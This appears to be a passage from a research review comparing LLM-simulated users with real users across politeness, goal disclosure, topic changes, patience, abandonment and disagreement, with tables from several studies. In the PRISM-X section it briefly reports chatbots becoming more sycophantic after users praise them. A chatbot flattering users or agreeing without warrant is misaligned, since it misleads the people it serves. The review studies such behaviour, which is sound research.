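A simulator can have the wrong average and still vary as much as people do. Suppose real users include polite words in 0% to 40% of their messages, depending on the person, with an average of 20%. Simulated users who range from 20% to 60% vary just as much, but their average is too high. If every simulated user is polite in exactly 20% of messages, the average is right but the users don't vary at all.

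In the planning tasks, simulated users wrote more formally than people overall and adapted their formality less to the subject. Wang and colleagues found that people wrote formally in 27% of conversations about travel but 71% of those about learning a skill, while simulated users ranged only from 70% to 88% across the four tasks. Simulated users were also far more polite, but neither group's politeness varied much by task. Between 4% and 7% of people's conversations were polite, compared with more than 99% of simulated users' conversations, though a politeness label with three values would hide finer variation.

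The length of simulated messages varies with the subject, but mostly not in the way that the length of real users' messages does. Across the realsim domains, the correlation between real and simulated word counts was between −0.02 and 0.26 for the prompted simulators, and 0.42 for the user language model. Shortening every simulated message by the same proportion would correct the average length but not this mismatch.

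GPT-5.2's average error rate is also misleading. With the generic persona, it differs from the human average by only 0.74, but the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which individual values would have to change for the two sets to match, is 4.02. If both sets of conversations were ranked by error rate, GPT-5.2's rate would be higher than the human rate at some ranks and lower at others.

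Adding an identity to the prompt may not restore the missing variety. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator first names and home cities from India, Kenya and Nigeria, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, and saw no obvious local features in its language. The prompted simulators in realsim had a richer vocabulary than people, meaning that their texts repeated words less, but the simulated users could still all share the same vocabulary.

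The Kuaishou records allow a comparison between individuals, though they cover actions such as liking and sharing videos rather than writing. Chen and colleagues divided how much each user's behaviour varied over time by how much users differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, whose behaviour varied much less over time than it did from person to person. For simulated users it was between 0.7 and 0.87, even though the models had each person's history to imitate. The range of mood was similarly narrower in the simulated customer-service chats. Real customers often wrote strongly negative messages, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive.

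## Do they say too much about their goals, and do they ever change the subject?

Simulated users often ask early for things that the real person thought of only later, and they volunteer more about their lives than real users do. In one direct comparison, real users changed the subject in 6% to 10% of their replies and simulators never did. The evidence on changes of subject is weaker than the evidence on saying too much, because many tests leave out conversations that wander.

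### Goals written with hindsight

Front-loading comes partly from how testers write the simulator's goal. To replay a real conversation, a tester has to tell the simulator what the person wanted, and the obvious source is the conversation itself. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a profile of each user from the finished dialogue, the files the person had uploaded and the files that existed at the end. The profile covered the product the user wanted, their constraints and preferences, their manner, and what would make them stop. The simulator had this profile from the start, so it had a preference the person formed in their seventh message along with those they began with. The published profiles do not mark which came first.

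One of their examples, translated from another language, shows the result. A person setting up a voice assistant asked in their third message whether it could have a female voice. The agent chose a Colombian voice named Salomé, and the person replied that Salomé was fine. By the seventh message they were having problems with that voice, so they asked for "the Mexican one this time" and for slightly faster speech.

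In the replay, the agent pointed out that the current voice was male and Colombian, and offered other regional voices. The simulated user immediately asked for a Mexican female voice by its technical name, es-MX-DaliaNeural, at 15% or 20% above normal speed. The agent's offer may explain why the simulated user mentioned a region, but not why it picked the same voice and speed that the real person chose four messages later, after trying something else.

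At the third message, this person had not yet had any trouble with Salomé, so they had no reason to want a replacement. They weren't holding back a detail, as people sometimes do because typing is a chore or because nobody has asked. Telling the simulator to reveal its wishes gradually could delay the request for the Mexican voice, but the simulated user might then ask for the change even if nothing was wrong with the first voice.

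A second example shows a difference only in timing. A real user in Kenya asked for a house-hunting app where landlords could list vacancies. In their third message they named it HomeZoo and asked for a backend (the part of an app that runs on a server), and later they asked the agent to put the project on GitHub and deploy it on a hosting service called Render. In the replay, when the agent asked which platform to build for, the simulated user gave the name, the backend software, GitHub and Render in a single answer, only part of which addressed the question.

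A profile can also contain things the user never asked for. In another session, a user wanted accurate speech models that would run on an ordinary processor. The agent suggested faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M, and the profile then listed both as the user's constraints. A simulator with this profile may insist on those two models, and the agent being tested then doesn't have to choose any itself.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate a fault, so they show that it happens but not how often.

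Shorter goals, such as the brief summaries that Naous and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used, remove some of the hindsight, but they too came from finished conversations. One of Liu and colleagues' goals, "Create a resume for an accounts assistant position", reveals little if the person opened with that request, but more if they first asked what jobs might suit them and settled on accounts after some discussion.

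### How much users give at a time

τ-bench allows a comparison without this kind of hindsight, because the people and the simulators work from the same written instructions. Both have every detail before the first message, so any difference must come from how they choose to share it. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people included 2.6 strings that looked like identifiers, such as order numbers, in an average message. UserLM-8b, the user language model from Naous and colleagues, included 4.8. The researchers contrast a typical customer, who writes "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", with a simulated one who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of the order.

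The gap of 2.6 to 4.8 is not typical. On Zhou, Sun and colleagues' similarity scale, different batches of people scored 97.9 against each other for how they share information. Against people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.9, GPT-4o 84.4 and UserLM-8b 50.8. For communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5. General models given the same instructions as people usually differ from them much less in how they share information than in how they write, though Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored only 55.7 for information.

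This suggests that the goal causes some of the front-loading in replayed conversations, and that a better goal would reduce it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the role-players may have copied details from the instructions, whereas a customer would have had to look them up.

Oddly, the worst of these scores belongs to a model trained on real users' messages. Naous and colleagues trained it on general aims to stop it repeating its goal, but τ-bench's instructions often include details as specific as a name and postcode, so the test may have caused the repetition they were trying to prevent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also think the simulators trained to imitate people follow complicated role-play instructions poorly.

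Naous and colleagues count how many words a simulated user's messages share with the stated goal, leaving out common words such as "the", and find that user language models share fewer than prompted assistants do. They take a low overlap as a sign that the simulator rephrases its goal and spreads it over several messages, but the measure captures only the rephrasing. If the goal is "plan a cheap trip to Lisbon", a user who opens with "need a budget getaway in portugals capital" has revealed all of it at once without repeating any of its important words.

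Readers can easily miss front-loading. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulator to state all its requirements in its first two messages, then asked people to tell the resulting conversations from ordinary simulated ones. The raters scored 50%, no better than guessing, with each "unsure" counted as half a mark. They scored 68% when the simulated user switched language. Ordinary simulated users already front-loaded in some conversations, as the Kenyan example shows, so the conversations with deliberate front-loading may not have looked very different. Annotators in the TRACER test, who had a real customer's conversation for comparison, noticed front-loading much more often.

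### Personal details

Liu and colleagues checked whether users mentioned their demographic details, their bodies or health, their relationships, their past, their plans or their beliefs. Simulated users disclosed more than real ones overall, and often brought up their relationships, past actions and plans. For example, a simulated user asking about a diet might mention a sister's wedding next month.

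The researchers removed personal details from the goals, so hindsight is an unlikely cause and the simulators must have made up most of these facts. Half of the prompted simulators also had a persona tailored to the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes", which makes it natural for the simulated user to mention the diagnosis.

Length probably accounts for some of the difference. The comparison uses the share of conversations that contain a given kind of detail, and the prompted simulators wrote far more than real users, so they had more chances to include one. A fair test would compare disclosures per hundred words, or only conversations of similar length. If simulated users still disclosed more, wordiness alone would not explain the difference.

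### Giving the simulator something to reveal later

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users reveal their needs gradually. They began by analyzing 16,000 real sessions with AI agents, half of them from their own company's assistant. In 75.9% of the sessions the user sent more than one message, and in 38.7% of those longer sessions the user corrected the agent at least once. People often come back with more to say, then, but these figures don't show how much of it they already had in mind at the start.

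PersonaForge starts with a real opening request from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model invents a person who might have sent it, with an occupation, a personality and some expertise. It then adds what Lv and colleagues call connected memories, which are facts about the person's situation that the tested agent can't see. For example, one invented finance manager is working on an acquisition in Ireland. The memories cover a proposed tax structure, a comparison of taxes in Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong, and the procedure for registering with the Irish tax authority. The simulator can bring up the memories one at a time.

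This method avoids hindsight because it builds the background from the opening request rather than the finished conversation. But the background is still complete before the simulator writes anything, so even if the finance manager first mentions Singapore late in the conversation, that interest doesn't come from the agent's answers.

Lv and colleagues created 40 personas and ran each with six versions of the prompt (240 conversations) to find out which parts of the prompt mattered. They measured gradual disclosure by dividing the average length of a user's later messages by the length of the first. The ratio was 0.80 with the full prompt and 0.58 without the connected memories. It fell to 0.54 when they kept the memories but removed the personality, the human flaws and the settings for behaviour, so the memories alone were not enough to keep the ratio high. The effect of removing the memories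 was modest compared with the variation between personas (Cohen's *d* of 0.31).

Lv and colleagues conclude that a simulator without hidden background puts all its information into the first message. The ratio can't establish that, because it measures length, not content. If the first message stays at 100 characters and the average later message shrinks from 80 to 58, the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.58 even though no information has moved into the first message. Something like this probably happened, since users without memories wrote shorter messages on average and each persona kept the same starting request in every version. A simulated user with no background may run out of things to add.

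A low ratio isn't necessarily unrealistic either. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' real sessions, a person opened with a long specification for a multiplayer game about rats, then sent much shorter messages that still added demands, such as better models, sound effects and a new interface. By PersonaForge's measure, this person would seem to have disclosed almost everything at the start. Without a figure for real users, we can't tell whether 0.80 is closer to how people behave than 0.58.

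### Changing the subject

The clearest figures on changes of subject come from Huang's same-prefix comparison, in which real users changed the subject in 6% to 10% of messages and the simulators never did. Huang thinks her prompt probably kept the simulators on topic. The comparison also covers only replies to an assistant that had just endorsed or challenged the user's opinion, and people may be more or less likely than usual to change the subject at that point.

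Even a rate this low would matter in a long conversation. If a user had a 6% chance of changing the subject in each message after the first, independently of what came before, 58% of conversations with 15 user messages would include at least one change. At a 10% chance, the figure would be 77%. These figures are only illustrative, because the real rate may rise or fall as a conversation goes on. But they show that a simulator that never changes the subject could leave out something that happens in most long conversations. Lu and colleagues' drift test, for example, ran conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the simulated user one topic for each.

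PersonaForge's simulated users did change topic by Lv and colleagues' definition, which counts any later message that introduces something the conversation had not referred to before. Removing the connected memories raised the rate (*d* = 0.36), and so did removing the persona's human flaws (*d* = 0.44). Lv and colleagues don't report the rates or compare them with those of real users, so it is unclear whether the increase made the simulated users more or less realistic. The definition is also broad enough that a user could change topic by losing the thread, adding a requirement or turning to an unrelated problem.

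A simulator can also change the subject when the real person did not. In a conversation in Azerbaijani from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a person asked for an Android music app, then decided they wanted an app for free calls instead. The agent explained that it couldn't build an installable version, and the person replied "ok". The simulated user made the same switch but then demanded a working app anyway. When the agent refused again, the simulated user dropped both ideas and asked for a calculator, which the real person had never mentioned, and the agent built it. The simulator's profile described a product to obtain, so it may have been trying to get any app that the agent could finish.

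### Why the evidence on topics is thin

Researchers often remove changes of subject before comparing simulated users with real ones. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations about a single task, which let them summarise each user's aim in one line. Similarly, participants playing customers on τ-bench have only the tasks in their instructions, so even the humans have little reason to change the subject.

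Some tests penalize simulated users for changing the subject. In one by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asks a factual question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". The assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The simulator passes if it declines and sticks to its question. This makes sense for testing whether an assistant can complete a task, because a simulator that abandons the task makes the result meaningless. But some real people would be happy to hear about unusual instruments, and a developer who chooses the simulator with the highest score will get one that always turns such suggestions down.

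Zhou, Hsu and colleagues have a label for messages that move to a different task, and the sessions in their harder set are long, with a median of 26 user messages, but they don't publish how often people switched tasks. When they measure how users react to errors, they also count a switch to another task as a negative response. That is right for a person who gives up on a calling app, but wrong for someone who got what they wanted and moved on to the next task.

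## Do they lose patience or give up?

Simulated users usually stay friendlier and more interested than real users when a conversation goes badly, although in one customer-service test most models agreed to less than real customers did. Their timing is harder to correct, since a simulator guided only by a prompt reacts weakly when the assistant gets worse. Researchers know much less about users leaving the conversation, because most experiments prevent it or record something else instead.

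### Frustration that doesn't show

Studies of patience tend to merge feeling frustrated, expressing frustration, and leaving. An annoyed customer may stay polite, one who types "ten days??" may still wait, and another may leave without complaining. Researchers can compare what people and simulators write and when they stop, but they can't compare feelings in the same way, because a simulator answering a survey is still playing a role.

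For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 participants to shop for clothes and shoes with a chatbot, collecting 4,146 conversations. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and ticked what they had felt at each turn, from a list that included "satisfied", "annoyed" and "frustrated". A language model and a group of outside readers then tried to judge the shoppers' feelings from the conversations alone.

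Neither the model nor the outside readers did well. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Measured against the shoppers' own reports of frustration, τ was 0.17 for the model's judgments and 0.12 for the outside readers'. The model and the readers agreed with each other much better, at 0.49, so they were probably responding to the same visible signs. Much of what shoppers felt barely showed in what they typed. A simulated user who sounds calm may therefore still be realistic, and a calm transcript from a real user is weak evidence that the person was content.

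### Meeting a bad assistant

Meshi and colleagues built two versions of the shopping assistant, one of them deliberately bad, and sent about one task in five to the bad version without telling participants which they had. They instructed the bad version to misread keywords slightly, focus on the shopper's least important requirement, repeat questions and add fun facts. Its product search also worked from incomplete information.

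Participants reported frustration at a rate of 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. These figures appear to be shares of turns. If so, even an assistant designed to irritate people frustrated them in only about one turn in six, though this may leave out some irritation because "annoyed" and "impatient" were separate options. Participants also knew they were using an experimental prototype that might work badly, which may have made them more forgiving.

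One person told the bad assistant that they needed weightlifting shoes with a raised heel. The assistant showed nearly the same shoes as before and asked about their flooring. The person pointed out that the results hadn't changed and finished with "Never mind. I'm good". A simulated user wanted walking shoes for travel, and the bad assistant asked whether that meant shoes to wear or containers for packing shoes. The simulated user chose a pair, answered further questions about terrain and colour, and in the fourth message explained again which pair it meant.

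The study tested three kinds of simulator, all using Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included the instructions that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress and that it could quit if annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations at every turn. The third was a model trained on the shoppers' messages. In the main test, the second and third simulators had access only to conversations with the good assistant and were then paired with the bad one. This tested whether they could react to bad treatment that their examples didn't contain.

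In Google's own account of *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two simulators, like real people, showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. The language model that judged frustration tends to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants, but it judged people and simulators by the same method.

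The published statistics help separate complaining from leaving. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each simulator and for people who used the same bad assistant. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | Shown good-assistant examples | Trained on good-assistant conversations |
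|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Criticising a product or feature | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| General negative feedback | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The bottom row shows a surprisingly small difference in complaints. A value of 0.02 means that the share of conversations with at least one general complaint differed by no more than about two percentage points between people and the prompted simulator. By far the largest difference is in length. The statistic doesn't show whose conversations were longer, but most people finished within three turns, and they left the bad assistant slightly sooner than the good one, so the prompted simulator probably stayed much longer.

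Conversation length is an imperfect measure of giving up, since shoppers also stop when they find something to buy. The instructions also asked participants who wanted to leave to tell the assistant why, so the data contain few, if any, silent exits, even from people who would normally have just closed the window.

### Interest that real customers don't have

Paid shoppers have little reason to walk away from a task. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service had a language model sell its services to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in payment.

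Chen sampled 374 of them, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and made same-prefix comparisons at 1,109 points, placed 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each customer's messages. Claude wrote the simulated messages, with a profile of each parent to work from. A language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a scale of closeness to buying:

- 0: resisting
- 1: exploring
- 2: engaging
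- 3: considering
- 4: deciding

The bias is the stage of the simulated message minus the stage of the real one. At one point, a parent who never bought wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting. The simulator wrote "How much?" at the same point, which counts as considering, so the bias was +3.

On average, the simulator overstated engagement by 0.40 of a stage for people who did not buy and by 0.09 for those who did. Among non-buyers, the customer was resisting in 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones, and considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. The share deciding to buy was 4.3% in both. A DeepSeek model in the same role overstated engagement by almost the same amounts, 0.43 of a stage for non-buyers and 0.10 for buyers.

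The average error of 0.09 makes the simulated buyers look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The simulation overstated buyers' interest by 0.20 of a stage at the first point and 0.28 at the second, then understated it by 0.20 at the third. For non-buyers, the overstatement grew from 0.25 at the first point to 0.50 at the last. The gap between the two groups' errors therefore widened from 0.05 to 0.71 over the conversation.

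Chen treats this gap as a failure to represent people whose interest fades. However, even a perfect simulator would show a gap, because it can't predict what a particular customer will decide. Suppose that after hearing the price, half of customers write "busy" (stage 0) and never buy, while the other half ask how to pay (stage 4) and do buy. A simulator that produces each reply half the time matches the population exactly. Its average stage is 2, so on average it overstates the non-buyers' stage by 2 and understates the buyers' by 2.

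Chen's attempted fix is consistent with this objection. A revised prompt told the simulator that it could be uninterested, stall, change the subject or answer curtly. The bias fell to 0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, which Chen interprets as moving the error from one group to the other. A well-calibrated simulator that couldn't see the outcome would also err in opposite directions for the two groups. About 28% of the service's customers paid. Weighted by the groups' real shares, the overall bias falls from about 0.31 of a stage with the original prompt to about 0.02 with the revised one, so the revised prompt may have nearly solved the problem on average. To find out how much of the remaining gap is avoidable, researchers could ask people to read the same openings and write the next message, as Ivey and colleagues did with WildChat.

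Another of Chen's results avoids this difficulty because it doesn't sort customers by what they eventually did. With the original prompt, the simulator was roughly right after a neutral question from the sales agent, when 3.5% of real messages and 4.7% of simulated ones were at the considering stage. It was much too receptive after a sales pitch, when the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones.

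The evidence comes from one company, and no human labellers checked the stages, although a second model that labelled a subset of the messages found a similar gap. Despite its title, the study doesn't measure leaving the conversation, because it compares the simulator with the real customer only at points where the customer wrote a message and the simulator had to write one too.

### Too much refusal and too much joy

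In the TRACER customer-service data, most simulators didn't say yes more often than real customers, so they weren't simply too agreeable. Chen and colleagues counted a customer as converted if they left contact details, and 51.24% of real customers in the test set did. When general models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Of the nine models without special training on these customers, including three made for role-play, only Doubao Pro converted more often than people. Because the human rate depends on how the researchers balanced the test set, it isn't the natural rate on the app, but the simulators played customers from the same set.

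A low conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean that simulated customers were impatient, because any conversation that reached 15 turns without contact details counted as a dropout. A customer who chatted pleasantly to the limit was recorded the same way as one who left in disgust, so a customer could be too cooperative and still never convert. Chen's sales data show how this could happen, since the simulated parents there became more interested without becoming more ready to pay.

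The general models were also poor at matching individual customers. Their outcome agreed with the real customer's in 50.7% to 58.4% of sessions, compared with about half for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the conversion rate closest to the human one, at 40.8%, but matched only 56.4% of outcomes. The finished TRACER simulator matched about 79% using the same kind of customer profile, so whether a customer agrees must be partly predictable, and the general models missed most of the predictable part.

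Liu and colleagues found that simulated users expressed more emotion than real ones, often joy, and gave much more positive feedback. They used a classifier to label each sentence of users' messages as neutral or as one of six emotions. About 19% of GPT-4o-mini's labels would have to change to match people's mix of emotions, compared with 2% to 5% of GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2 still differed from people by about 27% in the kinds of feedback it gave, so a realistic mix of emotions doesn't guarantee realistic reactions to the assistant's answers.

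The user language model was also close to people on average, at 3%, but the emotions it expressed didn't vary with the subject as theirs did. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, though some of that sadness was probably in the lyrics rather than felt by the writer. These figures don't cover people who gave up early, because realsim leaves out short conversations.

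### Making simulators impatient on purpose

Simulators' patience could make an agent look better than it is. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which kept cooperating when it made mistakes. Simulators also help the agent in other ways, such as giving more information up front, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of patience.

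Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, varied impatience separately. They created four difficult versions of a cooperative simulated user played by GPT-4.1-mini. Five agent models served each version on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of train, hotel and restaurant booking tasks. The last column shows how far the agents' success rates fell relative to the cooperative version, averaged across models and benchmarks.

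| Type of user | What the simulated user does | Average relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Asks for things the agent's tools can't do, such as choosing a train seat | 12% |
| Tangential | Brings up unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Impatient | Becomes abusive, makes threats or demands speed | 11% |
| Incomplete | Sends very brief messages or stops in mid-sentence | 18% |

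The simulated user can become impatient when the agent reports a failure, or when the user has supplied everything the agent needs and still has no result. Each trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. A typical line is "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!" These triggers tie anger to what the agent has done, which a general instruction to be impatient may not do. The escalation rules draw on research about angry customers, but Shim and colleagues didn't fit them to how often real chatbot users lose their temper.

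Impatience did the least damage on average, but its effect varied by agent. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 92.7% to 90.7%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%. All five agents apologised much more to impatient users. Shim and colleagues think these apologies hurt the weaker agents by using up their limit of 30 steps, which delayed the task and gave the user more reason to be angry. The step limit may explain part of the fall.

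Describing difficult behaviour in the simulator's prompt was less effective than triggering it with rules. When simulated users were impatient and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 92.4% of MultiWOZ tasks with the prompt-only simulator and 80.1% with the rule-based one. Human judges found the rule-based simulator's impatience more realistic in 83.3% of comparisons. But they were comparing two simulators, so this doesn't show that either one resembles real customers.

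These angry users also can't leave early. To give every agent a fair chance at the task, the program checks that the user has passed on all the necessary information before it lets the conversation end. A user who threatens to leave therefore has to stay and cooperate. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can finish a job, but it means the experiment covers expressed anger and not abandonment.

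### Too little negative behaviour, or the wrong moment?

Simulators show the wrong amount of negative behaviour and show it at the wrong times, but the timing is the more fundamental problem. The amount varies widely between models. A developer can increase it with a few sentences in the prompt, as Chen did, but getting the amount right doesn't make a simulator react to the right things. ConvApparel provides the strongest evidence, because it randomly assigned people to assistants, so the change in their behaviour must come from the assistant. The prompted simulator was allowed to quit but still adapted poorly, while the simulators that learned from human conversations adapted better to an assistant they had never seen.

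That conclusion applies mainly to what users write. The evidence on when they leave is thinner and less encouraging. *ConvApparel*'s best simulator still differed from people far more in conversation length than two groups of people differed from each other (0.44 against 0.03, though the human comparison used the good assistant). *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), which tests whether altering a model's internal activations helps it predict when real users leave, warns that simulators that never give up can succeed at tasks that real users would have abandoned. Similarly, a test can record drift that a real user would not have seen because they would already have left.

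## Do they disagree with the assistant as people do?

Simulated users disagree with the assistant differently from people, sometimes less and sometimes more. On τ-bench, some politely change their plans where people make accusations or insist, and in open-ended chats simulated users praise the assistant far more than people do. But when an assistant takes a position on something the user has claimed, four of the five simulators in one study pushed back more often than real users did. The main simulator in that study tended to dispute false claims, sometimes even ones that the person it was playing believed.

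### Polite changes of plan

In the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o playing a customer changed strategy in 19.1% of its messages, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs. A typical simulated customer wrote, "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead." People were more likely to write things like "This is ridiculous".

In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent found the wrong booking. The human participant rejected it and later typed "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to the wrong one, a trip between Seattle and Dallas. Phrasing objections as requests may be part of a broader habit of asking questions, since Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of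 messages, about twice the human rate.

The 19.1% figure covers all of GPT-4o's messages, so it does not show that the model gives in after the agent makes an error. The count also relies on set phrases such as "instead", so a customer who asks for a red suitcase instead of a blue one raises the rate even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

The direction of the difference also depends on the model. On the subset of 50 tasks, people changed strategy in 12% of messages and GPT-5-mini in 8%. GPT-5-mini used emotional words in 1.3% of messages, the same rate as people, but in 0.7% when it was told to push back and to show frustration after errors.

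### Praise and criticism

Real users usually don't comment on an assistant's answer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label about 239,000 WildChat messages that followed an assistant's reply. About 14% criticised the reply, 1% praised it, and the rest did neither.

Among the over-positive simulators that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini differed most from people. About 45% of its feedback labels would have to change to match people's, compared with 7% for the user language model. The evidence on explicit criticism is weaker because such criticism was rare. The labelling model found only 15 cases in the 90 conversations that Liu and colleagues used to check it.

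Simulated users also agree too readily. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. A language model rated both groups of users from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and unwarranted agreement. Real users averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41, and the simulated users' ratings rose as the conversation went on.

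The twins were nevertheless about as sensitive as people to sycophancy from the chatbot. When the chatbot became more sycophantic, the user tended to become slightly more so in the next message, with a regression coefficient of 0.057 for both groups. The chatbots tended to become more sycophantic after a person did, but less so after a twin did. These are correlations between successive messages, so they don't prove that one side's behaviour caused the other's.

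A simulator can also criticise about as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues gave simulators the openings of real conversations, and included extra conversations with criticism so that 37% of the real messages were critical. Their published figures imply that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model criticised the assistant in about 33% of messages. But only 42% of its criticisms came where the person had also criticised, compared with 37% expected by chance. The 14-billion-parameter version criticised in about 70% of messages.

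Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. It criticised the assistant at 65% of the points where people had, and almost never elsewhere. Gemini had also labelled the real messages and judged the simulated ones, which may have inflated its score.

How often a simulated user should criticize the assistant depends on the setting being tested. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents, and found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of messages. A simulator that matched WildChat users would criticize far too rarely for that setting.

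### When the assistant takes a side

Huang's same-prefix comparison covers 1,777 moments in WildChat where the assistant clearly challenged (855) or endorsed (922) a position the user had stated, and where both the person and the simulator replied. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, wrote the user's next message three times for each conversation prefix. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled each message as pushback or not, without being shown who had written it.

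People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. The stance gap *D* is the simulator's change in pushback minus the human change:

*D* = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is −17 to −8. Luna disagreed more than people in both situations, but its rate was the same whether or not the assistant had taken its side. The gap was −17 points in a random sample of 300 moments that included users who left without replying.

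The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misread the request, often beginning with "I meant", compared with 5.7% of people's messages. Huang did not count these as pushback. A language model classified 40 of them, 19 as insisting on the original request in different words and another 19 as reinterpreting it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. The gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points if 30% to 50% of such messages are pushback, and disappears if all of them are.

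The judge is another source of doubt. Huang worked alone and collected no human labels. Her judge found only about 45% of the labelled disagreements in a public set of conversations. It also missed some short messages in which real users repeated a challenged request, an error that would make the measured gap too small. She tried two other judges on 100 conversations each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a gap in the same direction, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one near zero.

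Without randomisation, it is less certain that the challenges caused people's extra pushback. This matters less for the comparison with Luna, which saw the same openings and did not reproduce the human pattern. Huang also used different methods to find challenges and endorsements. Among conversations selected in a single batch, the gap was −8 points, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Her challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, people pushed back after only 8% to 10%, so her result may not apply to milder disagreement.

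### Disputing what is false

Luna's pushback made more sense when Huang had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct. When the assistant had endorsed a user's claim, the model judged that claim. The table shows how often each kind of reply drew pushback.

| Assistant's reply | People | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
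| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People pushed back about 12 points more after a challenge than after an endorsement, whether or not the assistant was right. Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. Its overall pushback rates after challenges and endorsements were identical, but this is partly a coincidence. It pushed back slightly more after challenges than endorsements when the assistant was right, and less when the assistant was wrong, and these differences cancelled out in this sample.

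The bottom row is the strangest, because Luna often argues against the person it is playing. One user believed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna objected that it fails because the infinite time is only an effect of the chosen coordinates. A language model that read 20 conversations with incorrect endorsements found that Luna had corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them and that no real user had.

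Huang did not plan this analysis in advance. The model that judged correctness also comes from the same family as Luna, so "incorrect" may partly mean that OpenAI's models disagree. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a smaller set of challenges, Luna still pushed back about twice as often against incorrect ones as against correct ones (49.5% vs. 25.4%). But people did too (26.6% vs. 13.8%), so real users may care more about correctness than the table suggests.

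A simulated user like Luna is a poor way to test whether a chatbot gives in to social pressure, because it pushes hardest when the chatbot is wrong and should give in. It could also spoil a test in which the simulated user is meant to hold a false belief, because it might start correcting the chatbot as the chatbot began to go along with that belief.

### Other simulators and two attempted fixes

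Huang ran GPT-6.1 Sol as a second simulator on all the conversations, and three Claude models on 200 of them. In every comparison, people's rates were about 20% to 21% after challenges and 8% to 9% after endorsements.

| Simulator | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | *D*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
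| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

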